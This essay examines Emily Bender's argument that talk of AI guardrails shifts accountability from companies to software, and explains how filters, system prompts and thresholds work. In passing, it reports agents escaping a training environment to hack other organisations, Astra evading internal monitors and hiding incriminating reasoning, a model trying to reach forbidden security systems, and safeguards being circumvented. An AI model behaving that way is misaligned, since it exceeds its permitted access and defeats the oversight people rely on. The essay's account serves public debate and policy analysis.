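# Emily M. Bender on AI guardrails, corporate accountability and the idea of an AI race

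## Who Emily Bender is and what she argues

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington in Seattle and one of the best-known critics of the companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI). Much of her criticism concerns language. She argues that companies, politicians and journalists describe software in ways that hide the people who build it, sell it and choose to use it, which makes it easier for those people to escape blame when it does harm.

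### Career and main works

Bender came to AI from the study of grammar. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she has a first degree in linguistics from Berkeley and a doctorate from Stanford (2000), with a dissertation on how speakers of African American English leave out forms of the verb "to be". She spent a year at a company writing a computer grammar of Japanese, joined the University of Washington in 2003 and became a full professor there in 2014. Her long-running technical project, the Grammar Matrix, is a starter kit that linguists use to build computer-processable grammars of very different languages. She has also served as president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society, according to the biography in Gulan's *‘Artificial Intelligence’ Isn’t a Tool*, an interview of October 2025. Nevertheless, she does not consider herself an AI researcher,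 according to a 2023 profile in TIME.

In an earlier campaign, Bender pressed researchers in language technology to always name the language they worked on, including English. They would test a program on English alone and treat the result as true of language in general, while work on any other language counted only as work on that language. Colleagues now call her recommendation the Bender rule. Her writing on AI often takes the same approach, asking what particular thing a general word stands for.

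Bender became known well beyond linguistics in 2021 through *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which she, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Google had fired two of the paper's four authors by the time it came out that March, according to *Parrots*, in the Princeton journal Startwords. The title phrase was still in use in December 2022, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he was a stochastic parrot and so was everyone else.

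Models were growing fast at the time. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues argued that nobody can properly document a dataset that large, that internet text over-represents the views of dominant groups, and that the environmental harm falls hardest on communities least likely to benefit. They also warned that people read meaning into fluent text even where nobody meant anything by it. They advised weighing the environmental impact and financial cost before starting, and collecting only as much data as one can document.

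Since then Bender has written often for the general public, frequently with the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In August 2022 the two began live streams picking apart examples of AI marketing. The streams became a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, in spring 2023, and it was still running in November 2026, when the episode *Sports Are About Bodies, Not Bots* (2026) criticised "AI coaches" in football. Their book, *The AI Con* (2025), grew out of the podcast. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, Hanna summarised the book's view of work by saying that AI will not take your job but will make it worse. Bender added that laws protecting workers' right to organise are an important kind of AI regulation.

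### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs, as are AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. In the basic form of training, the model receives a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible token (a word, part of a word or single character) is to come next. After "the cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability and "of" a very low one. The training procedure compares the estimate with the actual next token, adjusts the model's parameters to improve the estimate slightly, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. Companies usually refine the model further by having people rate sample answers and using the ratings to adjust it again. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to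 the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

Bender calls such a program a "synthetic text extruding machine". Extruding means forcing material through a shaped opening, as factories do to make pipe or pasta, and the image fits her view that the output has the shape of writing but nobody meant it. She told Hendrix that scientists under pressure to publish now use these machines to make "paper shaped objects" more quickly. She told Gulan that an LLM automates mimicry of how people use language, and that the danger is that people will mistake a machine whose output looks like a doctor's or a lawyer's for one that can do their work.

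Her argument for this is linguistic. In the Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender*, she argued that languages are systems of signs, and that a sign joins a form (sounds, letters) to a meaning. In her view, a program that has received only the forms therefore cannot have learned the meanings. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller illustrated this with an octopus that listens in on two people chatting over an undersea cable between separate desert islands. The octopus learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. It handles small talk well enough, but when the other islander asks how to fend off a bear, it can't help because it doesn't know what any of the words refer to.

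Human readers supply the meaning that the octopus lacks. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that people have to "imagine a mind behind the text" to make sense of language at all, and that they do so by reflex even when a machine produced it. Her example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It followed simple rules. Given "You hate me", it could return "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to see through the program, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Readers who imagine a mind behind a machine's text also come, without noticing, to treat that mind as someone to blame for it.

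None of this settles how much a trained model can do. Next-token prediction is a training task, and people find out what abilities it produces by testing the model. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the parrot comparison "increasingly contested", and both Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell published updates on it in 2026.

### Three claims and what joins them

Bender argues that people who call for guardrails on AI (limits meant to keep an AI system from causing harm) shift responsibility from companies and their staff to software, which nobody can hold to account. She rejects the idea of an AI race because it implies that one future is inevitable and that everyone is obliged to run towards it. She also argues that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "superintelligence" and even "AI", which she regards as a marketing term, have no solid definition, so people who use these terms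 without defining them say nothing definite.

Whether the subject is safety, geopolitics or vocabulary, Bender asks who is acting and who benefits from the wording. "The AI rejected your application", for example, leaves out the people who bought the program, set its threshold and decided to let the output stand, and this omission benefits them. Bender also points to American policy documents that appeal to an arms race with China, and counts such appeals among the ways the idea of AI helps to centralise power. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI a vague term that is also "a means to avoid accountability" while technology executives collect billions in investment and public money. Her remedy throughout is the one she gave Gulan, that regulators should keep their attention on "the people and organizations that are actually acting in the world".

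Bender criticizes AI systems and institutions more than individual users. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) complain that people hear criticism of the technology as an accusation that its users are bad people. They say their quarrel is with the systems, the companies behind them and the governments in thrall to those companies. Fortune (2026) reported similar remarks by Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who uses "accountability laundering" to describe a company saying that it doesn't know what happened and that the algorithm did it.

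The question about who benefits is the weaker half of the method, because a wording can benefit the people who use it and still be accurate. The journalist Casey Newton makes roughly this point about the companies' warnings of catastrophe. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) writes that one can reasonably accuse the companies of marketing, blame-shifting and trying to capture their regulators, but he still thinks the warnings deserve to be taken seriously. It is also possible to accept one of the three claims and reject another. Someone might think AGI is well defined, or that the race with China is real, and still agree with Bender that when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company that sold it should be held responsible.

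### Accountability, responsibility and liability

"Answer for it" can mean accountability, responsibility or liability. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. Responsibility, in the sense that matters most here, concerns who deserves the blame or credit for what happened, and it usually depends on what a person knew and could control. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it.

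Suppose a removal firm's driver parks the van on a slope and forgets the handbrake, and the van rolls through a neighbour's fence. The driver is responsible because they forgot the handbrake. In many countries the firm is liable, even if the owner was at home asleep, because the law makes employers pay for harm their staff cause in the course of their work. The driver is accountable if the owner can demand an explanation and warn or dismiss them. If the driver leaves the job that night and nobody can question them, they are still responsible but no longer accountable. The van can't be held accountable, because it can't explain what happened.

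Bender sometimes uses "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably. She writes that people who make a decision have clear "responsibility" for it, and then that software makes "that accountability" harder to trace. The distinction hardly matters in everyday use, but it matters more when asking whether companies really escape either, since a firm may pay every claim against it in full and never explain what went wrong, or explain itself at length to people who have no power to punish it. AI agents make the distinction more pressing. Medsker and Virmani (2026) write that agents now delete databases, advise patients and draft legal documents, and that the central question has become who is accountable when an agent gets such things wrong.

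### The setting in autumn 2026

That question reached a wide public in the second half of 2026. UW News' *UW researchers respond to recent concerns over AI risk* (2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI announced that swarms of its agents had escaped a training environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic then announced that its own agents had broken into outside organisations. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew 159 million views, by Newton's figure. The heads of leading AI companies were soon calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins,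 and Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, quotes the speech as an example of the "broken metaphors" around AI. In October the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the MIT professor Max Tegmark debated whether the OpenAI breakout was a case of rogue AI or of human error. Etzioni (2026), in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*, reports that they could not agree on that, but that neither trusted companies to regulate themselves and both wanted to limit an AI system's access to what its task requires. Bender continued to argue her side during these months. In September she and Hanna discussed essays by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg on "superhuman AI" in the podcast episode *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), and in November she spoke to the Seattle television station KIRO 7.

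UW News asked five researchers at Bender's university, not including her, whether the hacks were a case of rogue AI or human error, which is a real instance of Bender's question about who is acting. Their answers differed. Franziska Roesner, a computer security specialist, came close to Bender's position. She found the hacks alarming because people were building complicated, connected systems without standard safeguards and auditing, not because of a runaway machine. Chirag Shah, who has written several papers with Bender, partly agreed with those who say the companies are using fear to distract from present harms, but he thought the security threat was also real and possibly more devastating.

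Bender argues that the companies' warnings are a distraction. In a BBC article excerpted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called them part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She raised the subject again in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on Wall Street. She worried that the money now pouring into the industry could be used to influence officials and steer regulation towards hypothetical future dangers. She said regulators should focus instead on existing harms to the environment, labour, education and healthcare. Policy debates, in her view, should start with the people living with those harms, who can describe what a data centre has done to their community, or what happens when they lose their work "because their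 boss says a machine can do their job". Her wording attributes the job loss to the boss's decision rather than to the machine.

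## What people mean by AI guardrails

People on every side of that autumn's debate talked about guardrails, but they meant very different things. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development but said it was possible to add guardrails. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", meaning himself. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reported the post and a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "without the necessary guardrails". Amodei was arguing for slower development, and his phrase could cover software, company rules or laws.

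### Software, company rules and laws

A technical guardrail is a measure in or around an AI system, such as a filter that blocks questions about making weapons. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) uses "guardrails" in this sense, for the filters on what was then Anthropic's most capable public model.

A company guardrail is a rule that a firm sets for itself or its customers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets out levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level requires. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened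 the protections, and released Astra on 3 September. The rule did slow the company down, but OpenAI's own people wrote the threshold, tested the model against it and judged the new protections good enough.

A legal guardrail is a duty or ban that a government can enforce. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

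That episode involved all three kinds of guardrail. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In response, Anthropic trained a new filter and started drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for grading the severity of such failures. The scale would be voluntary, unlike the export order. Some laws now require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so company rules can also be legally binding.

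Writers often switch between meanings of "guardrails" without noticing. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, begins by asking for clear boundaries on what AI systems may do and how much autonomy they have, which sounds like an engineering task. A few paragraphs later, Wray wants companies to cooperate on safety standards and independent evaluations, then warns about what will happen if "competition outpaces guardrails", and then tells policymakers to demand transparency. A reader who agrees with all of it still doesn't know whether engineers, executives or policymakers should act first, and each group could reasonably think the job belongs to another.

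### How technical guardrails work

If someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison, several measures may affect its answer, and different people are in charge of each.

The model's training comes first. After the basic training on next-token prediction, company staff write down what the model should and should not help with, in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution. People or other models then score sample answers, ranking a refusal above a poison recipe, for example, and the model is adjusted to make refusals more likely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company also engages workers through outside data platforms to compare answers and probe the model for weaknesses. OpenAI uses a variant it calls "safe-completions", which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes as its latest safety training for preventing disallowed content. It rewards answers that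 help as far as is safe, where older methods trained a flat refusal. Both approaches give the model a strong tendency to withhold poison recipes, but no line of code in the model forbids them, so an engineer can't confirm the ban by inspecting the code.

The next kind of guardrail is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The model processes these instructions along with the user's message, so an instruction to decline questions about poisons makes a refusal more likely. A company's product staff write the system prompt for its own chatbot. Another business that builds a product on the same model either writes its own or uses none.

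Filters are separate programs, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. A classifier scores how likely each piece of text is to belong to a forbidden category, and the system intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff revised one such classifier. They rewrote the rules that separate allowed from forbidden content, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. When this filter is triggered, the system passes the user's request to Opus 5, a less capable model.

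OpenAI has also built a filter that reads a written policy each time it checks a text, so staff can change the policy without retraining the filter. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that this is slow and expensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. Internally, OpenAI uses faster filters to select which content needs the slower check.

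The remaining measures limit the tools and data the system can reach. They matter most for agents, which can do damage only through what people have connected them to. Engineers can leave out a tool, make a folder read-only, cut off the internet or require a person's approval before a payment. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it gave the system access to outside sources such as Google Drive and to a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), and added safeguards for the new risks. With Astra, a monitor can pause a task and ask the user to review the next step. The developer chooses which tools to offer, a customer's administrator chooses which to switch on, and the user chooses which accounts to connect. An agent with no access to a database can't delete it, whatever text the model produces, so these limits have an advantage over training and instructions, which depend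 on the model producing the right text.

### Choosing an error rate

A filter can miss a harmful request (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Adjusting a given filter to make fewer errors of one kind usually leads to more of the other.

In this invented example, a chatbot company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter gives each request a score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, while a threshold of 0.8 blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

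| Invented example | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 19,980 | 999 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 4.7% | 47.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks 18,981 more harmless ones, about 211 for each harmful request stopped. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests are about weapons that could kill thousands of people, but it clearly isn't if they are from students who want their homework done. The right threshold can't be determined by mathematics alone, so somebody at the company has to decide.

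The example also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a filter. The strict setting handles 98.0% of requests correctly and the lenient one 99.9%. Switching the filter off would also give 99.9%, because only the 1,000 harmful requests would be handled wrongly.

The quality of the filter limits which pairs of error rates a company can choose, and a better filter can reduce both kinds of mistake. The company also partly chooses that quality, since it depends on how many people work on the filter and how long managers are willing to wait before release.

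Anthropic made such choices in public with Fable 5. It launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. It knew that the filter would frustrate legitimate users and "chose to make this tradeoff". According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks in another test, which covered long tasks for agents. In August, Anthropic's revised filter cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, partly by distinguishing harmless questions from risky ones more accurately and partly by allowing harmless questions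 that the company had previously blocked as a precaution.

Customers push companies towards leniency. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. That is one founder's account, and Anthropic had said in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve the safeguards over time. Still, blocked customers complain and can leave, while people who could be harmed when a safeguard misses a request mostly don't know that the threshold exists.

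Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users, which let it target them more narrowly and block fewer harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's apology, in which Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that visible safeguards would mean more false positives for a while. Making the safeguards visible matters for accountability because people can't ask a company to explain a limit they don't know about.

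Companies also set different limits for different people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, and that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the version with looser safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can broaden refusals for accounts it considers risky, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

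### How reliable the measures are

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026. Testers sent the model single harmful requests in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy. Without standing instructions, 94.67% of the responses were harmless, compared with 99.53% on Anthropic's chatbot site, where the model had standing instructions. That is a difference between about 53 harmful responses per thousand and about 5. With the instructions, wrong refusals rose slightly, from none to 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

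Anthropic graded strictly, counting some answers that discouraged drug use as failures because they included practical detail. It also ran these tests without the filters and monitoring that it uses in practice, so the figures don't measure how often the whole product fails. Much can still depend on the customer, because a business that connects to the model directly and writes no safety instructions starts from the worse of the two rates. Newer models don't always score better on this measure. The earlier Fable 5 scored 96.94% without instructions, about two points above its successor.

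People who try to get round the safeguards succeed more often. On OpenAI's tests of such attempts in cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch. If a filter behind the model caught 90% of those, and its mistakes were independent of the model's, fewer than one request in a hundred would get past both. But the mistakes may well be related, because a request worded to look innocent can get past both the model and the filter.

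Agents need different tests, because the danger comes from what they do with their tools. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with security systems nearby that they were not supposed to touch. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Monitoring became less dependable, however. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes escape the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information.

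No developer promises a perfect guardrail. The filter that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the particular technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more routine programming work, and Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Wray says that people can remove the safeguards from these models and run them where nobody is monitoring.

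Outside testing can expose such weaknesses, but someone then has to act on the results. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside evaluators alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants mandatory repairs and a "clear allocation of responsibilities" so that testing doesn't become a formality.

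### The case for guardrails on use

In *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, New York University researchers Dhar and Sedoc (2026) accept that AI will stay unreliable and argue that it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees from the systems themselves. They therefore argue that governments and companies should put guardrails around how people use the systems and around the consequences.

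Dhar and Sedoc draw on their experience with DBOT, a group of AI agents they built to value companies in the manner of their colleague, the well-known valuation expert Aswath Damodaran. If asked to value the same company twice in a day, with no new information, Damodaran gives the same answer, but DBOT may not. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average, so for a share that it values at $100 on average, about one run in three comes out below $93 or above $107. Dhar and Sedoc worked hard to reduce this variation but could not eliminate it. They accept 7%, but would trust the system much less if the figure were 30%.

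How much variation in an AI system's answers is acceptable depends on the task. A person designing a house may welcome several different answers, while a patient asking about their mental health needs consistent ones. Dhar and Sedoc conclude that regulators should set rules for each use separately, specifying how much a system's answers may vary and what its boundaries are. A financial product might have to disclose how much its answers are expected to vary. An AI companion might need age checks, limits on the relationship, some transparency about its reasoning and a way to detect that a user is at risk.

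They model their proposal on finance. American regulators fined many brokers and banks in the 1990s for failing in their duties to clients, new laws followed, and firms set up compliance departments to prevent harms they should have foreseen. The proposal gives duties to firms and would create departments of people whose job is to see that the firm meets them, so it is hard to dismiss as a way of shifting responsibility onto software.

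The proposal has gaps, though. Variation measures consistency, and a system can be consistently wrong. A companion app that gave every suicidal teenager the same bad advice would show no variation. Dhar and Sedoc's boundaries are meant to address that, but they are much harder to quantify. The meaning of "guardrails" shifts here too, from legislation and company self-monitoring at the start of the article to technical features such as risk detection near the end, and the article doesn't settle who is liable when one of those features fails. Dhar and Sedoc also write that AI companies have no compliance departments because there are no regulations to comply with. That was already out of date, since in September Anthropic had described its compliance framework for Californian and European AI rules.

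A more basic difficulty is that some harm happens before there is a use to regulate. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still part of the company's own development work, with no customer or product. A rule about use would have prevented the break-in only if it also covered what a company does with a model before selling it.

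## The argument that software cannot be held accountable

When a guardrail fails, somebody should have to explain why and take the consequences. In Bender's view, only a person or an organisation can do that, and people forget this when they talk about restraining "AI".

Bender and Hanna discussed guardrails in May 2025 on an episode of the podcast AI Inside, *Emily Bender & Alex Hanna* (2025), which has a segment called "Can We Build Effective AI Guardrails?". Bender made the underlying point most plainly in October 2025, without using the word "guardrails", when Gulan asked her how to keep human accountability at the centre instead of handing critical decisions to opaque algorithms. She called this "relatively simple" and said to apply the existing rules that hold people, companies and governments accountable for their decisions. "It doesn't matter if they roll dice, read tea leaves, or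 ask a chatbot", she said, because they are still making the decisions.

The argument about guardrails is therefore a reconstruction, which joins those remarks to her wider criticism of how people talk about AI. It runs as follows:

1. Only people and organisations can answer for their conduct and bear the consequences.
2. Talk of "guardrails on AI" makes the software the thing that needs restraining.
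3. Attention, and then duty, moves away from the people who built the software and put it to use.
4. So rules should bind people and organisations.

Bender has stated the opening premise and the conclusion almost outright. The two steps in between are partly inference, because they take what she says about "AI" in general and apply it to one word.

Bender's conclusion about regulation doesn't depend on her claims about wording, so a reader can accept the word "guardrail" and still agree with it. If only people and organisations can answer for harm, and somebody ought to, then rules should bind them, whatever the safeguards are called. The claims about wording explain why regulators might get this wrong.

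### Whether software can answer for anything

A chatbot can produce an explanation, and even an apology, on request. In the summer of 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. Stanger and Schneier (2026) recall in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that xAI blamed a code update it described as independent of the model, and that the apology appeared under Grok's name. People usually take an apology to mean that someone accepts the blame and is ready to put things right. Grok had no money to pay anyone and no job to lose, and it couldn't have changed xAI's procedures, as the people who ran the company could.

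Retraining or deleting a model is closer to repairing a product than to punishing an offender, even though it can change future behaviour as punishment does. The developer decides whether to retrain the model, does the work and then sells the result. The people who were harmed have no part in it.

Companies are a harder case for the premise because they have no mind or body either, yet the law holds them to account. Perhaps lawmakers could do the same for software. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots. But a company can answer for harm because it owns things and has directors whom a court can question. Lawmakers could give software its own compensation fund, but people would have to pay into it, and if claims were limited to that fund, the developer's other assets would be safe. The premise is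 partly a claim about current law, but changing the law in this way could easily make the problem Bender describes worse.

### When nobody could have known

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more serious difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Blame usually depends on what a person knew and could control. This rarely causes trouble with an ordinary machine, because if it fails, either the manufacturer designed or built it badly or the operator misused it. But a machine that learns ends up following rules that nobody wrote down. Matthias argued that the manufacturer and the operator can't predict such a machine's behaviour even in principle, so it would be unfair to blame them. He concluded that society must either stop using these machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

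Matthias doesn't blame the machine, so he and Bender agree that software can't be held accountable. But he challenges the further assumption that some person always deserves the blame instead.

Bender's dice analogy is a good reply to part of this argument. A landlord who rolls dice to choose between tenants can't predict the result, but nobody would accept that as an excuse for turning a family away. He chose to use dice knowing he couldn't control how they would land.

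The comparison is imperfect because the landlord knows every way the dice can fall, while the developer of an AI agent may not know everything the agent could do. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deletes a customer's archive in a way that none of the testers had thought of. The company knew that the agent might do something unexpected, but not that it might do this. How much blame the company deserves depends on how likely and how serious the surprises were, and on what it did to limit them.

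Surprises of this kind are now familiar enough to plan for. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington's Information School told UW News that people should expect unforeseen exploits "by default" when a complex system has tools for interacting with other complex systems. A company that knows this can test for longer, cut off the agent's access to important data, or wait. If it does none of these, people can fairly blame it for taking the risk, even though nobody predicted the particular accident. This closes much of Matthias's gap, but not all of it, because a careful company can still be unlucky.

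The gap concerns who deserves blame, and doesn't by itself release anyone from accountability or liability. An unlucky company may still have to explain what it did, and the law may require it to pay, as with the removal firm whose driver forgot the handbrake.

Bender's remark also fits advice better than it fits agents. An official who asks a chatbot for direction must then decide whether to follow the answer. An agent may take hundreds of steps without asking anyone, so the human decisions come earlier, when somebody chooses to run it and connects it to a database or a bank account. Bender's point still holds for those decisions, but they are decisions to accept a risk. People usually judge someone who took a risk more leniently than someone who chose the harm, and the dice remark does not allow for that difference.

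The argument also leaves open how to divide the blame when several parties contributed to the harm. Speaking to Gulan, Bender attributed the decision to whoever consults the chatbot. In June 2024 she told the Carnegie Council that she wanted the seller to be "on the hook" too, so that OpenAI would be liable if ChatGPT produced libel or dangerous medical information. If a clinic gives a patient the wrong dose on ChatGPT's advice, the first remark implies that the clinic is responsible and the second that OpenAI is. The two could share the blame, but a judge or regulator would still need to know how much each should bear, and "they are still making the decisions" doesn't help with that.

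### Blaming the computer

Bender's worry goes back at least to *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), in which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four reasons why nobody answers for harm that computers cause. So many people contribute to a system that no one person seems to be at fault. People treat bugs as inevitable. They blame the computer. And software companies insist on owning their programs while refusing liability for them. One of her main cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987.

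The computer makes a good scapegoat because blaming it is often half true. When a bank clerk says the computer got a customer's balance wrong, a fault in the program may have produced the wrong figure. But because the customer now has an answer, nobody asks who wrote the program, or who at the bank decided that its results didn't need checking.

Stanger and Schneier give recent examples that fit Nissenbaum's point about ownership. OpenAI argued in a court filing that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and also invoked the constitutional protection of free speech. In the spring of 2026 xAI told a court in Colorado that every choice in building Grok is an expressive act. Earlier, when Grok praised Hitler, xAI had pointed to a code update and let the apology go out in Grok's name. The two positions may be legally compatible, but together they would give the company the rights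 of an author with very few of the duties.

Nissenbaum wrote 26 years before ChatGPT, about programs that nobody mistook for a mind. That helps Bender in one respect, because companies can then escape scrutiny without any hype about intelligence. But it also weakens the case against the word "guardrails". If bank clerks could blame the computer without that word, persuading people to drop it might not achieve much.

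### Whether guardrail talk lets companies off

A highway authority puts up the guardrail on a mountain road, but the driver is still responsible for the driving. The phrase "guardrails on AI" seems to treat the AI as the car, and it doesn't mention a driver. The premise about restraining software has roughly the same omission, and several writers have made similar complaints about the wider debate. Domino and Weedon (2026) write in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that much of the discussion treats risk as an objective property of AI models, to be handled with taxonomies, red lines and safeguards. They argue that people choose which risks to name and measure. Presenting those choices as a technical problem, they say, puts technical fixes ahead of rights and remedies, and affects who gets the job of dealing with the harm. Sinha also thinks that the usual terms for AI misdirect public concern.

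But many people use "guardrails" for rules that bind companies. Sirota (2026), a journalist, wrote in September that technology "oligarchs" want the public to believe that government can't possibly "guardrail" AI. He countered that liability law has limited the risks of earlier technologies. His use of the word does not shift responsibility onto software. He worries that companies have bought enough political influence to stop politicians from passing liability laws for AI.

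The word has a similar legal meaning in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA). The article argues that as the federal government withdraws regulation, more of the responsibility falls on the businesses that deploy AI. If so, adding legal guardrails could relieve those businesses of some responsibility, since a firm that has met every written requirement can say it did everything asked of it. That would support Bender's fear, though for a reason unrelated to treating software as a person.

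So the premise about wording is true of only some talk about guardrails. It fits best when a speaker means a technical guardrail and doesn't say who has to build it.

Even then, the companies have a good reply. A company's staff choose what a filter blocks, so a guardrail is also evidence about the company. In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, the philosopher Kevin Mills starts from the fact that people increasingly ask technology companies to take responsibility for what they create. Building guardrails is one way of doing so. When OpenAI publishes the share of hacking requests that its model refuses, outsiders can later hold it to that figure. A company that had never mentioned guardrails would be harder to criticise, because nobody could show that it had fallen short of its own standard.

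This works only if someone can make the company keep to the standard. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* says that companies enforce their own rules when convenient and that governments regulate when it suits them politically. It also calls for an independent body to provide public-interest oversight. The law essay *Against AI Half Measures* says that disclosure doesn't produce accountability on its own. A published failure rate is much more useful to a regulator who can order repairs than to a customer who can only complain.

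A company can also use its guardrails as a defence. After a sixteen-year-old boy killed himself, his parents sued OpenAI. According to Stanger and Schneier, the company answered that he had circumvented ChatGPT's guardrails. In OpenAI's account, responsibility moves away from the company, as Bender's argument predicts, but it moves to the boy rather than to the software. The defence also raises questions about OpenAI's own decisions, such as how easy the guardrails were to get round and whether the company knew that other users had done so. The existence of a guardrail therefore doesn't settle who is responsible, and both sides in a dispute can cite it.

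*Against AI Half Measures* also objects that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails skip the question of whether some AI systems should exist at all. This objection is probably stronger than the one about wording. Bender made much the same point to the Carnegie Council. She wanted people to ask of every piece of automation what task it performs, why anyone wants to automate it, how its developers have tested it, and who suffers when it fails. She thought some systems would never be built if people always asked these questions. She also said nobody can properly test a chatbot sold as good for everything, because there is no way to test "everything". Guardrails apply only after someone has decided to go ahead with a system, so people who debate only guardrails have already accepted that decision.

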